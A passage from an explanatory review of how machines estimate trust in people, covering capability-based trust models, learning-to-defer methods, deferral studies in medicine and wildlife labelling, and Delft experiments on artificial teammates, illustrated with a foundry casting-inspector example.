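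Suppose inspecting a casting takes two capabilities, spotting surface marks and reading shadows in an image. A new inspector starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 for each. They succeed on a casting that needs 0.5 for surface marks and 0.3 for shadows, so these become the lower limits. They then fail on one that needs 0.6 and 0.8, which become the upper limits. A new kind of casting needs 0.4 and 0.6. Its surface requirement is below the inspector's lower limit, so trust depends only on the shadow requirement and is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.4.

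The example also shows a weakness. The inspector may have failed only because of the shadows, but the failure also lowered the upper limit for surface marks. For a casting that needs 0.7 for surface marks and 0.1 for shadows, trust in the inspector fell from 0.6 to 0, even though the inspector may have excellent eyesight.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model online with 284 people in the United States. Participants rated how much sensing and processing ability an automated vehicle would need for each of four driving tasks. They watched short videos of a simulated vehicle succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, then rated how much they trusted it to do the fourth. The model predicted these trust ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two existing models.

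The human data therefore test only natural trust, although the model's mathematics works in both directions, as the paper's title indicates. The data show that the model predicts fairly well what people will believe about a vehicle after watching it. To test a robot's trust in a person, the researchers invented tasks and a trustee with fixed capabilities, then checked in simulation that the model's estimates approached the values they had chosen. They did not measure any real person's ability in that test.

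### Dividing work by artificial trust

*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) uses the model to decide whether a human or a robot should do each task. The robot gives the task to whichever has the higher expected reward, which is trust times the reward for success, minus the cost of using that worker. It learns the human's limits by fitting them to the share of tasks the human has succeeded at, while its own capabilities are known from the start.

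The researchers ran ten simulations of 500 tasks each. The simulated human had capabilities of 0.55 and 0.75, the robot had 0.7 and 0.4, and the human cost more to use. They compared the method with random allocation and with a published rule that assigns each task to the cheapest capable worker and discards tasks neither can do. The table gives median results in percent, with reward as a share of the maximum possible.

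| Method | Team success | Human success | Robot success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trust, human's capabilities known | 80 | 96 | 74 | 47 |
| Cheapest capable worker, capabilities known | 79 | 72 | 83 | 38 |
| Random allocation | 66 | 74 | 58 | 10 |
| Artificial trust, capabilities learned | 77 | 95 | 72 | 41 |
| Cheapest capable worker, human overestimated by 0.1 | 79 | 67 | 88 | 38 |

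Artificial trust earned the most reward, but the team succeeded no more often with it than with the rule. While the robot was still learning about the human, the team succeeded slightly less often than under the rule with its inaccurate figures. Some of the advantage in reward comes from the scoring. The researchers counted each discarded task as a failure by the human or the robot, chosen at random, and deducted that worker's cost from the reward even though nobody had done the task.

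The robot learned the simulated human's capabilities quickly. The limits for each capability started 1.0 apart, and after the human had done 20 tasks, their combined distance from the true value was about 0.14. But the human's successes and failures followed nearly the same formula that the robot used to estimate trust, so real people will probably be harder to learn about.

The payoffs the researchers chose for the simulation also made it hard for a newcomer to get started. The robot gives the human a task beyond its own abilities only if its trust in the human is above about 42 percent. For a task that requires 0.5 of both capabilities, its trust in an unknown human is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so it keeps a task that it is likely to fail and the human could do. Ali and colleagues warn of a related problem, that an early failure on an easy task can lower the estimate so far that the human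 gets no more tasks of that kind and cannot correct it.

### Judging people by their choices

Robots that work near people often need to predict what somebody will do next. A common model assumes that people usually choose the option that is best for them, but sometimes don't. It gives the probability of an action as

P(action) = e^(β × value of the action) / the sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions.

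The number β (unrelated to the Beta distribution) is called the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the best option. At β = 0.5, someone choosing between an option worth 8 and one worth 0 picks the worse one about 2 percent of the time. If the better option is worth only 2, they pick the worse one about 27 percent of the time.

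A robot can estimate a person's β from the choices it observes. Suppose the castings software estimates that shipping a certain casting is worth 8 and scrapping it is worth 0. It assigns a 90 percent probability to the inspector's β being 0.5 and a 10 percent probability to it being 0. The inspector scraps the casting. The probability of that was 1.8 percent if β is 0.5 and 50 percent if β is 0, so the software lowers its probability for the higher value from 90 to 24 percent. If the inspector scraps another such casting, it falls to about 1 percent. After just one scrapping, the inspector would have to ship about five such castings to bring the probability back to 90 percent.

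But the inspector may have scrapped both castings because they were too rough, a defect that the software's records leave out, as in the earlier example. In that case the inspector chose well, and β fell because the software's model didn't include roughness. The formula cannot distinguish this from carelessness.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. In one setting, the walkers stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. A drone that kept updating β made less certain predictions about where the walkers would go next and gave them more room. It almost always stayed at a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than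 drones with a fixed high or low β, which came closer to the walkers. When the walkers went straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well. The updating drone also gave older observations less weight, for the same reason as the forgetting factor.

This is a better use of a low score than blaming the person. A drone can keep its distance from an unpredictable person whatever the cause, but the castings software has to identify the cause, because it should defer less to a careless inspector and more to one who has noticed a defect missing from its records.

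*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to robots that learn what people want. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. The robot estimates β for each goal it knows about. If β is low for all of them, the robot can conclude that its list of goals is incomplete, instead of settling on the wrong goal that fits best.

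The check can fail when the robot's list of goals is long. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, some goal on the list may explain any single push fairly well, and the robot will mistake whatever is left unexplained for noise. It takes many varied pushes to show that no goal on the list explains them all. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) gives a way to calculate how long a robot will take to notice that its model does not fit, which matters if it is moving towards someone in the meantime. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets both β and the person's goal change over time, and uses graphics processors to update its predictions quickly enough for a moving robot. Faster updating shortens the delay but doesn't tell the robot whose fault the mismatch is. To find that out, the foundry would have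 to ask the inspector why they scrapped the castings.

### What the record leaves out

Even with honest checks and a simple count, a precise estimate requires a large sample. If an inspector's true error rate is 5 percent, the foundry must cut open about 450 castings to estimate it to within two percentage points. Separate estimates for four kinds of casting would require about 1,800. By then the inspector may have new glasses or a new shift, and the oldest checks would no longer reflect how they work. Discarding those checks makes the estimate more current but less precise.

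The way a foundry chooses which castings to check can distort its estimate of an inspector's reliability more than the small number checked. Suppose the inspector is wrong 5 percent of the time and the software 10 percent, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 castings, they will disagree on 140, and the inspector will be wrong on 45 of those. If the foundry cuts open only the castings on which they disagree, the inspector's error rate will appear to be 32 percent, more than six times the true figure, and the foundry will never discover the five castings that both got wrong. A random sample avoids both problems, although most of the castings it destroys will turn out to be as everyone expected.

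Willingness is harder to estimate than competence, because a foundry can cut open a casting to check an inspector's verdict but cannot directly check whether the inspector tried. An inspector who cannot see a crack and one who did not bother to look give the same wrong verdict. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model can include honesty or integrity as a capability, but somebody would have to decide how much integrity inspecting a casting requires, and a failure would still not show which capability was lacking. Ali and colleagues leave willingness out and model only capability.

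A good record can also mislead if people know that someone is keeping it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. Giving more weight to valuable transactions would make it harder to earn such a rating on trivial sales, but it would not stop an inspector from looking carefully only at the castings they expect the foundry to check.

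The foundry could learn a little more by showing the inspector pictures of the missed castings again, when the inspector is rested and has no quota to meet. If the inspector finds the cracks this time, they probably had the skill before, but tiredness, haste or indifference could each explain the misses. Behavioural cues, such as how long the inspector looked at each casting, may help to narrow down the cause, but a person can look at a casting for a long time without paying attention to it.

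## Training a system to hand cases to people

Suppose half of the foundry's castings are smooth and half have a pitted surface. The software judges 95 percent of the smooth castings correctly but only 60 percent of the pitted ones, because it confuses pits with cracks. The inspector judges 80 percent of the smooth castings and 90 percent of the pitted ones correctly. Alone, the software would score 77.5 percent and the inspector 85 percent. If the software judges the smooth castings and passes the pitted ones to the inspector, they score 92.5 percent.

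Engineers can train a model to make this division itself, an approach called *learning to defer*. They use past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer. The model learns both to judge cases and to pick out those it should pass to the person. Its estimate of the person is therefore part of what it learns, rather than a separate score like those described so far. Most evidence that this works comes from simulated people, or from answers real people gave without knowing a system would use them.

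### Why the software's confidence is not enough

In an older approach, *rejection learning*, a model declines to answer when it is unsure, regardless of who will answer instead. This happens to suit the inspector above, who is good at the castings that confuse the software. But another inspector might be right about 98 percent of smooth castings and 50 percent of pitted ones. Passing the pitted castings to this inspector would lower the overall score from 77.5 to 72.5 percent, while passing the smooth ones would raise it to 79 percent. The software's confidence is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on that confidence would send both inspectors the same castings.

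To solve this problem, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer. In one of its examples, a model is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, so it passes every suspected case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patient would be better off with the unsure model. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

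The idea can be written as a *loss function*, a formula for what training should make as small as possible. For a case x, let y be the correct answer, h(x) the software's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. The loss is the average over all cases of

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The software's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, and the person's only on the cases they receive. If the original inspector gets the pitted castings, the loss is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.075, which is the 7.5 percent of castings that the pair gets wrong.

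Rejection learning has the same first term but adds a fixed penalty for every case passed on. Madras and colleagues, whose own loss uses probabilities instead of counted mistakes, prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. The penalty then represents that constant loss.

The loss is smallest if the model follows the earlier rule for equal stakes and hands a case to the person whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. But the model now has to learn both probabilities from examples, for every kind of case.

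### A loss that a computer can minimise

Training changes a model in many tiny steps, each of which should reduce the loss a little. A count of mistakes can't guide these steps, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves every verdict the same. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*, but a poor substitute can teach the wrong behaviour. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) tested its own version of the 2017 method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The model learned never to pass a case to the expert. Its own loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so training never favoured deferring.

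Their surrogate treats "ask the inspector" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 between "cracked", "sound" and "ask", and chooses whichever gets the largest share. For each training casting, the loss is

−log(share of the correct verdict) − [m = y] × log(share of "ask").

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct verdict a large share. The second rewards it for giving "ask" a large share, but only if the inspector was right about that casting. Otherwise, the model learns only to give the correct verdict.

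Suppose the image of a pitted casting never makes either verdict more than 60 percent likely. The average loss is then smallest when the shares are in proportion to 0.6, 0.4 and the inspector's 0.9. The same calculation for smooth castings gives this table.

| Casting | Likelier verdict | Other verdict | Ask the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Pitted | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

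The software correctly keeps the smooth castings and passes the pitted ones to a person. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this holds in general. They call their surrogate *consistent*, meaning that if a model could be any function and training made the surrogate as small as possible, the model would decide every case in the way that minimises real mistakes.

The guarantee means less for an actual model, which has a limited structure and learns from a limited number of examples. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency might not guarantee much if the best rule is too complicated for the model to represent. The proof also assumes that the inspector's recorded answers are a fair sample of their future answers.

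Another method is to train one model to judge castings and a second to predict when the inspector will be right, then compare their confidence. This method is also consistent, but it can waste a small model's capacity. A model too simple to learn both kinds of casting should concentrate on the smooth ones and leave the rest to the inspector. If it is trained without regard to the inspector, it will compromise between the two kinds and may do badly on both. In 200 simulations of this situation, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average. This advantage depended on a setting that stopped the model from learning to answer cases the expert got right, and the two methods did equally well without it.

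Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human annotator by drawing on about 50 stored answers for each photograph. The annotator alone was right 95.2 percent of the time. Joint training reached 96.3 percent and the separate method 95.1 percent. The jointly trained system handed 48 percent of the photographs to the annotator, while the other handed over only about 21 percent, so its advantage may have come largely from relying more on the annotator.

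Their test on offensive tweets gives a reason to check the fairness of the whole system and not just its parts. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 in the false positive rate. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03. When the separate method divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449.

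### Several people, and people the system has never met

With several inspectors, the model can have a separate "ask" option for each. The best choice is still whoever is most likely to be right, but it becomes harder to learn. Suppose the software is 95 percent sure of a verdict and every inspector is right 90 percent of the time. With one inspector, the ideal shares are 0.50 for the verdict and 0.47 for asking. With ten inspectors, they are 0.095 for the verdict and 0.090 for each inspector. The verdict still ranks first, as it should, but a much smaller training error could reverse the order.

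Training also requires answers from every inspector, which are expensive to collect. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral model. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to list the plausible answers, and sends ambiguous cases to the expert who seems most suitable based on a short assessment. With little data, this approach matched or beat trained systems while using up to 91.3 percent fewer expert answers.

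A new inspector has no answers in the training data, and treating every newcomer as average can lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of all inspectors are right about 95 percent of pitted castings and the other half about 45 percent. Their average is 70 percent, which is higher than the software's 60, so a system built for the average inspector would pass pitted castings to all of them. A system that could tell the two groups apart would pass pitted castings only to the good inspectors, and accuracy on those castings would rise from 70 to 77.5 percent.

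Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of that person's past answers. In one version, the system gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. For a pitted casting, it would rely mainly on the newcomer's results on other pitted castings. The method works only if the newcomer comes from the same population as the experts used to train the system. That may be true of radiologists with similar training, but it would be riskier to assume for an inspector who learned the job in another industry.

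### People who get tired

Even a familiar expert's accuracy can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. The paper's rule for handing cases to an expert can take into account the time and whether the expert was right when last checked. The method was tested on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real image annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for one that ignored time.

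The researchers also replayed the annotators' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. There were only 200 answers per annotator, too few to be sure of the smallest gain.

Little of this improvement came from tracking how well the person was doing during the session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about whether the annotator had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. The system had mostly learned when in a session each annotator usually got worse. Feedback mattered more when an annotator departed from that pattern, but even in a sudden slump it added only about 0.6 points for the annotator who declined most. A system can therefore adjust well to how a person usually tires and still be slow to detect a change from that pattern.

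A system that stops passing cases to a tired inspector cannot detect when they have recovered, because it gets data on their accuracy only from the cases it passes to them. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use these accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and want the records used only to decide whether to pass a case to a person.

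### People who are busy

All these rules assume that the inspector has time for every casting the software passes on. If 50 of every 100 castings are pitted but the inspector can look at only 30 of them, each one they take raises the expected number of correct verdicts by 0.3, and the pair gets 86.5 percent right instead of 92.5. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each person in each period, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still be too large on some days.

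Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for how each case handed to a person tires them for the next. In their simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as the cases add up. In one example, it starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and falls towards 70. The system is trained with upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work, and it learns to hand over the cases where the person will help most. The method beat earlier ones on four sets of images, but the people in these tests were simulated with formulas. Each case tired them equally, however hard it was, and they never recovered during a session. An inspector who receives only difficult castings might tire much faster.

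Language models can pass questions to people, who then have a queue to work through. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defers to a person when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from a review, including the delay to later questions. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, a review as 1 and the delay as 2. The system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 70 percent. If the queue grows and the loss from delay rises to 5, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

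The system has to learn how often the language model is right at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only when an expert reviews an answer. If it overestimated the model's accuracy early on, it would stop asking for reviews and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume a low accuracy until reviews show otherwise. They assume that the experts are always right, so the system does not estimate how far to trust them.

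### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) gives a way to decide when to accept the judge's choice. Developers collect a small set of comparisons that people have made and measure how often the judge disagrees with those people at different levels of the judge's confidence. They start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it step by step, as long as they can be reasonably sure that disagreement stays below a chosen limit.

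Suppose the limit on disagreement is 10 percent and the developers want to be 95 percent sure of meeting it. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the judge decides 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on ten, or 5 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge decides 300 comparisons and disagrees on 27, or 9 percent. The true rate could then be as high as about 12 percent, so this threshold fails. The developers keep the threshold at 0.9, and the judge abstains when its confidence is lower, leaving those comparisons for someone else to decide.

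This works as long as higher confidence goes with less disagreement. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), that link breaks down as the number of candidate answers grows, which makes the guarantee unreliable. The paper restores the link by splitting the choice into two stages and calibrating each.

Both guarantees are about agreement with people, not correctness. If the people in the sample preferred long answers to accurate ones, a judge with the same preference would pass easily. Neither method's threshold depends on how well the remaining comparisons are decided, and whoever decides them may find them difficult too. In this respect these judges are closer to rejection learning than to learning to defer.

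### Evidence from medicine

In the best-known medical study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns when to accept a diagnostic model's reading and when to leave a case to clinicians. On records from breast cancer screening in the United Kingdom, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers. The researchers calculated that it would reduce clinicians' workload by 66 percent. The study used stored records, so no clinician received a case from the system and then decided it.

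Researchers still test newer methods in similar ways. Mou and colleagues used real chest X-rays but a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy fell during each day in a pattern from a study of fatigue. They measured how reliably the system scored patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking the time of day into account raised the result from 0.792 to 0.837. They exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a hospital could be smaller.

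Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested what clinicians do when an AI system passes them a decision. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases based on real hospital records. Each patient was short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the system's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the predictions likely to do harm and displayed "the model defers to you".

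The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions on conditions where the AI's prediction was one that the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians missed 42 percent of the needed treatments, but would have missed 31 percent if they had behaved as they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the deferral message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the condition that had no prediction.

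The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice and 2 points among those who had. The study was not designed to compare these groups, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more likely to be physicians.

This experiment is better evidence about live decisions than any simulation, but it has weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also report finding a problem with case selection after collecting the data. They made the deferral unrealistically good by using the known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction. A real system would miss some, and clinicians would see those wrong predictions.

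### Does it help to tell people that the system deferred?

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that it helped to tell people when an AI model had deferred to them. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers told participants so for only half. They also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction.

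People were right 58.4 percent of the time when they got no message and 61.9 percent when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this. Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

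The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. A participant looking at a photograph had one question to answer, and the message told them it was hard. A clinician had three conditions to consider, and the message covered only some of them and appeared next to predictions about the others. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other tasks and people. The foundry could not assume that the message "the software is unsure about this casting" would make its inspector more careful. If the screen also said "surface crack: unlikely", the inspector might stop looking for other flaws.

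### What stored answers cannot show

The 92.5 percent figure for the castings depends on the inspector still being right about 90 percent of pitted castings after the system starts passing them on. The inspector gave the stored answers when pitted and smooth castings arrived together and nobody had marked any as difficult, so those answers cannot show how well the inspector will do with only pitted castings all day. If accuracy on pitted castings fell to 75 percent, the pair would score 85 percent, no better than the inspector alone.

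In the wildlife study, overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the deferred photographs. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96 percent of the original photographs correctly, but the participants scored only around 60 percent on the deferred ones. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had balanced the deferred photographs between ones the model got right and wrong, so the message cannot account for the gap. Much of the gap probably arose because the deferred photographs were harder. Engineers can correct for difficulty with stored answers to the same kind of case, but they have no stored answers from people who knew that the system had deferred.

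The foundry can collect that evidence by running the system on randomly chosen days and having the inspector judge every casting on the other days. It would then cut open a random sample of castings from both sets of days, including some that the software judged without the inspector. On some of the days with the system, the foundry could also leave out the message that the software has deferred, to see whether the message changes how many cracks the inspector misses.

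## Experiments with people and artificial teammates

By cutting castings open, the foundry can learn how often an inspector is wrong, but not why. A machine that works alongside people might learn more by watching, for example, how fast they work, whom they help and whether they do what they promised. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have explored this idea in simple computer games that last about ten minutes. They have also studied what happens when a machine reveals its estimate of a person or acts on it.

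### A supermarket game

In the Delft group's first game, Centeio Jorge and colleagues looked for outward signs of ability, benevolence and integrity. They recruited 54 people, mostly through their own contacts. Each participant spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two artificial agents, X and Z. Each agent displayed a product it needed, and the participant chose which one to help. The other agent treated this as a refusal and asked for something else. Participants finished a task by pressing "Collected" or "Give up". The researchers counted it as a lie if a participant pressed "Collected" without having the product.

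The scoring gave people a reason to lie. Delivering a product earned the participant and the team 10 points each. Lying also earned the participant 10 points, but the team lost 5. If the participant gave up, each lost 5. Someone who cared only about their personal score could therefore press "Collected" repeatedly without fetching anything.

The agents followed a fixed script and did not judge anyone during the game. The researchers computed the cues afterwards from a log of each participant's actions.

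| Quality | Cues computed from the log |
|---|---|
| Ability | Time per completed task; moves per completed task, adjusted for distance; moves per unit of time |
| Benevolence | Share of completed tasks that were for agent X |
| Integrity | Lies and give-ups as shares of accepted tasks; how unequally the participant spread them between the agents |

They compared these cues with two measures of success. Absolute success was the number of tasks the participant completed for X, and relative success was that number divided by the number of tasks X presented. Participants also rated their own ability, integrity and benevolence towards X.

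To make people's behaviour vary, the researchers divided them into four groups. One played the plain game, and another could see every product from anywhere in the shop. The researchers asked the third group to imagine that X was a friend and Z was a newcomer, and the fourth to imagine a temporary job that paid according to their personal score.

### What the cues revealed

Participants' overall ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated at about 0.5 with relative success and 0.3 with absolute success, so they account for about 25 and 9 percent of the variation in those measures. A machine could not observe these ratings during the work, because people gave them after the game. By then they knew how much they had helped X, and some of the questions were about whether they had looked out for X. The correlations therefore mostly show that people can report what they have just done.

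The links between the cues and the separate qualities were weaker. The share of help that went to X correlated at 0.3 with self-rated benevolence, moves per unit of time at 0.2 with self-rated ability, and honesty at 0.1 with self-rated integrity. Giving up did not correlate with self-rated integrity. Centeio Jorge and her co-authors had no independent measure of anyone's benevolence or integrity, so they could not tell whether poor cues or inaccurate self-ratings explained the weak correlations.

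The strongest correlations resulted largely from how the measures were defined, as the researchers acknowledge. The share of help that went to X had a correlation of 0.8 with relative success, but both figures depend on the number of tasks completed for X. If a participant who completed 18 tasks for X and 12 for Z had instead completed 12 for X and 18 for Z, and X had presented the same number of tasks, both figures would have been a third lower. Similarly, time per task had a correlation of −0.7 with absolute success. In a ten-minute game, someone who needs 30 seconds per task can complete about 20 tasks, while someone who needs a minute can complete only about ten.

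Relative success is also an odd measure of willingness to help. Because helping one agent meant refusing the other, a participant who helped both equally and never failed would complete only about half of what X asked for. X would rate this person below someone who ignored Z. The castings software could make the same mistake if it counted the time an inspector spent on another production line as unwillingness.

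The game hardly tested integrity, because almost nobody lied or gave up, even in the group with the imaginary pay. No real money was involved, and Centeio Jorge and her colleagues suspect that participants felt watched, since they were on a call with the experimenter while they played. The story about friendship seems to have affected people's feelings more than their actions. Participants who heard it rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 in the plain game, but X received about 60 percent of the help in both groups.

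The game also could not show that somebody was unable to do a task. Each task ended in a success, a lie or a give-up, and the researchers counted give-ups against integrity because they considered every task feasible. That may be reasonable for fetching groceries, but it would be unfair in the foundry, where an inspector who hands a difficult casting to a colleague may be honestly admitting the limits of their skill.

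### Did people follow a strategy instead?

Centeio Jorge and her co-authors concluded that people's strategy mattered more than the qualities the experiment was designed to measure. They asked 50 of the participants to tick their goals from a list. Thirty-nine said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, 34 to collect them as fast as possible, 26 to pick products that were easy to recognise, and 25 to pick nearby ones. Fifteen had wanted to help both agents equally, and only two had wanted to help X in particular.

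The researchers attribute this to people weighing the reward for a task against the effort it takes. If they are right, an agent could predict which task someone will do next by learning what they find easy, without judging their character. In the foundry, suppose an easy casting takes 20 seconds to inspect properly and a difficult one takes a minute, but the inspector earns the same bonus for each. Software with this information could predict that the inspector would rush the difficult castings, and the foundry could change the bonus instead of blaming the inspector.

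This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers added the question about goals after a pilot and described it as exploratory. They did not infer participants' strategies from the log or check whether those strategies predicted behaviour better than the cues did. The answers may also reflect the instructions, since the researchers had told participants that their job was to help the agents collect as many products as possible. At most, the experiment shows that a story about friendship or pay has little influence on how people play a game that rewards speed.

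### When the cause lies outside the person

A person's willingness can also depend on the machine judging it. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by the Delft group in which a machine's malfunction made its human teammate less willing to collaborate. The paper describes a loop in which the machine's estimate of a person affects its decisions, and the results of those decisions affect how far the person trusts the machine. The person then behaves differently, which changes the machine's estimate.

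Such a loop could start in the foundry if a fault made the software flag dozens of sound castings. The inspector might stop taking its warnings seriously and look less carefully at the castings it flags. The software's estimate of the inspector's willingness would then fall. The estimate might be accurate, but repairing the software would do more good than replacing the inspector. The foundry could notice this by recording the software's errors alongside the inspector's.

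Workload is another cause outside the person. In *adaptive aiding*, a system gives an operator more help when it detects overload and less when they can cope. It can estimate workload from the operator's performance or from physiological signals such as heart rate, brain activity and pupil size. The foundry might slow the conveyor belt when these signals suggest that the inspector is struggling. This differs from estimating how far to trust someone, because even an excellent inspector can be overloaded. Workload mainly helps to explain why the same person is more reliable at some times than at others.

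But physiological signals can have more than one meaning. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* cites research in which pupil dilation, eye openness and the length of people's gaze indicated how far they trusted an autonomous agent. An inspector's pupils may widen because the casting is hard to judge, in which case the inspector needs more help, or because the inspector doubts what the software has just displayed and needs a better explanation. Eye tracking also requires equipment that a rescue team assembled in an emergency is unlikely to have.

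Planning around workload is difficult even without sensors. In her dissertation, Centeio Jorge describes a table that designers can use to record whether each team member is able, willing and permitted to do each part of a job. She tried adding each member's expected workload, but the experts who tested the table told her that such figures would be very hard to obtain. She gives the example of working out a person's workload when chopping ten potatoes. The experts also disliked entering so much information, although they valued the detail.

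### Telling people how far the machine trusts them

People may want to know how much a machine trusts them if it acts on that judgement. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of telling them. Each of the 120 participants spent up to ten minutes in a simulated disaster area with a robot called RescueBot, finding six victims and bringing them to safety. The participant and robot had to carry critically injured victims together, but either could rescue the others alone. Trees, stones and rocks blocked some rooms, and participants used buttons to tell the robot what they were doing.

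RescueBot kept separate scores for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. For each task, it had a competence belief and a willingness belief, which both started at 0. After each relevant event, it updated them as follows:

new competence = old competence + f

new willingness = old willingness + f + P

The number f is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the event is, and is negative if the event counts against the person. P adjusts for the assumption that people prefer easier tasks. Trust in the person for that task is the sum of the two beliefs, kept between −1 and 1. RescueBot also had a confidence value that rose when its observations agreed with each other. It relied on the person for a task only if both trust and confidence were above set thresholds.

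Suppose both beliefs about rescuing victims are 0.3, so trust is 0.6. The participant then reports a critically injured victim who is not there. RescueBot subtracts 0.4 from each belief, so trust falls to −0.2 if we leave out P. If the participant instead reports a mildly injured victim who is not there, RescueBot subtracts 0.2 from each belief, and trust falls to 0.2. Two events that each add 0.2 to both beliefs would make up for the more serious false report.

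This rule is easy to follow, but it treats a false report as evidence of both incompetence and unwillingness, so it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake about which room the victim was in. It also rewards people for announcing their plans. RescueBot's trust in someone's searching rose as soon as they said they would search a room. It fell when they reported a victim in a room they had not said they would search, even though the aim of the game was to find victims.

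The researchers compared a basic version, in which RescueBot did not mention its trust, with five others:

- Short messages in the chat explained each change in trust as it happened.
- A live bar chart displayed trust for each task in green, yellow or red, with a matching emoticon but no explanation.
- Live charts displayed competence, willingness and confidence, and explained the changes when the participant pointed at them.
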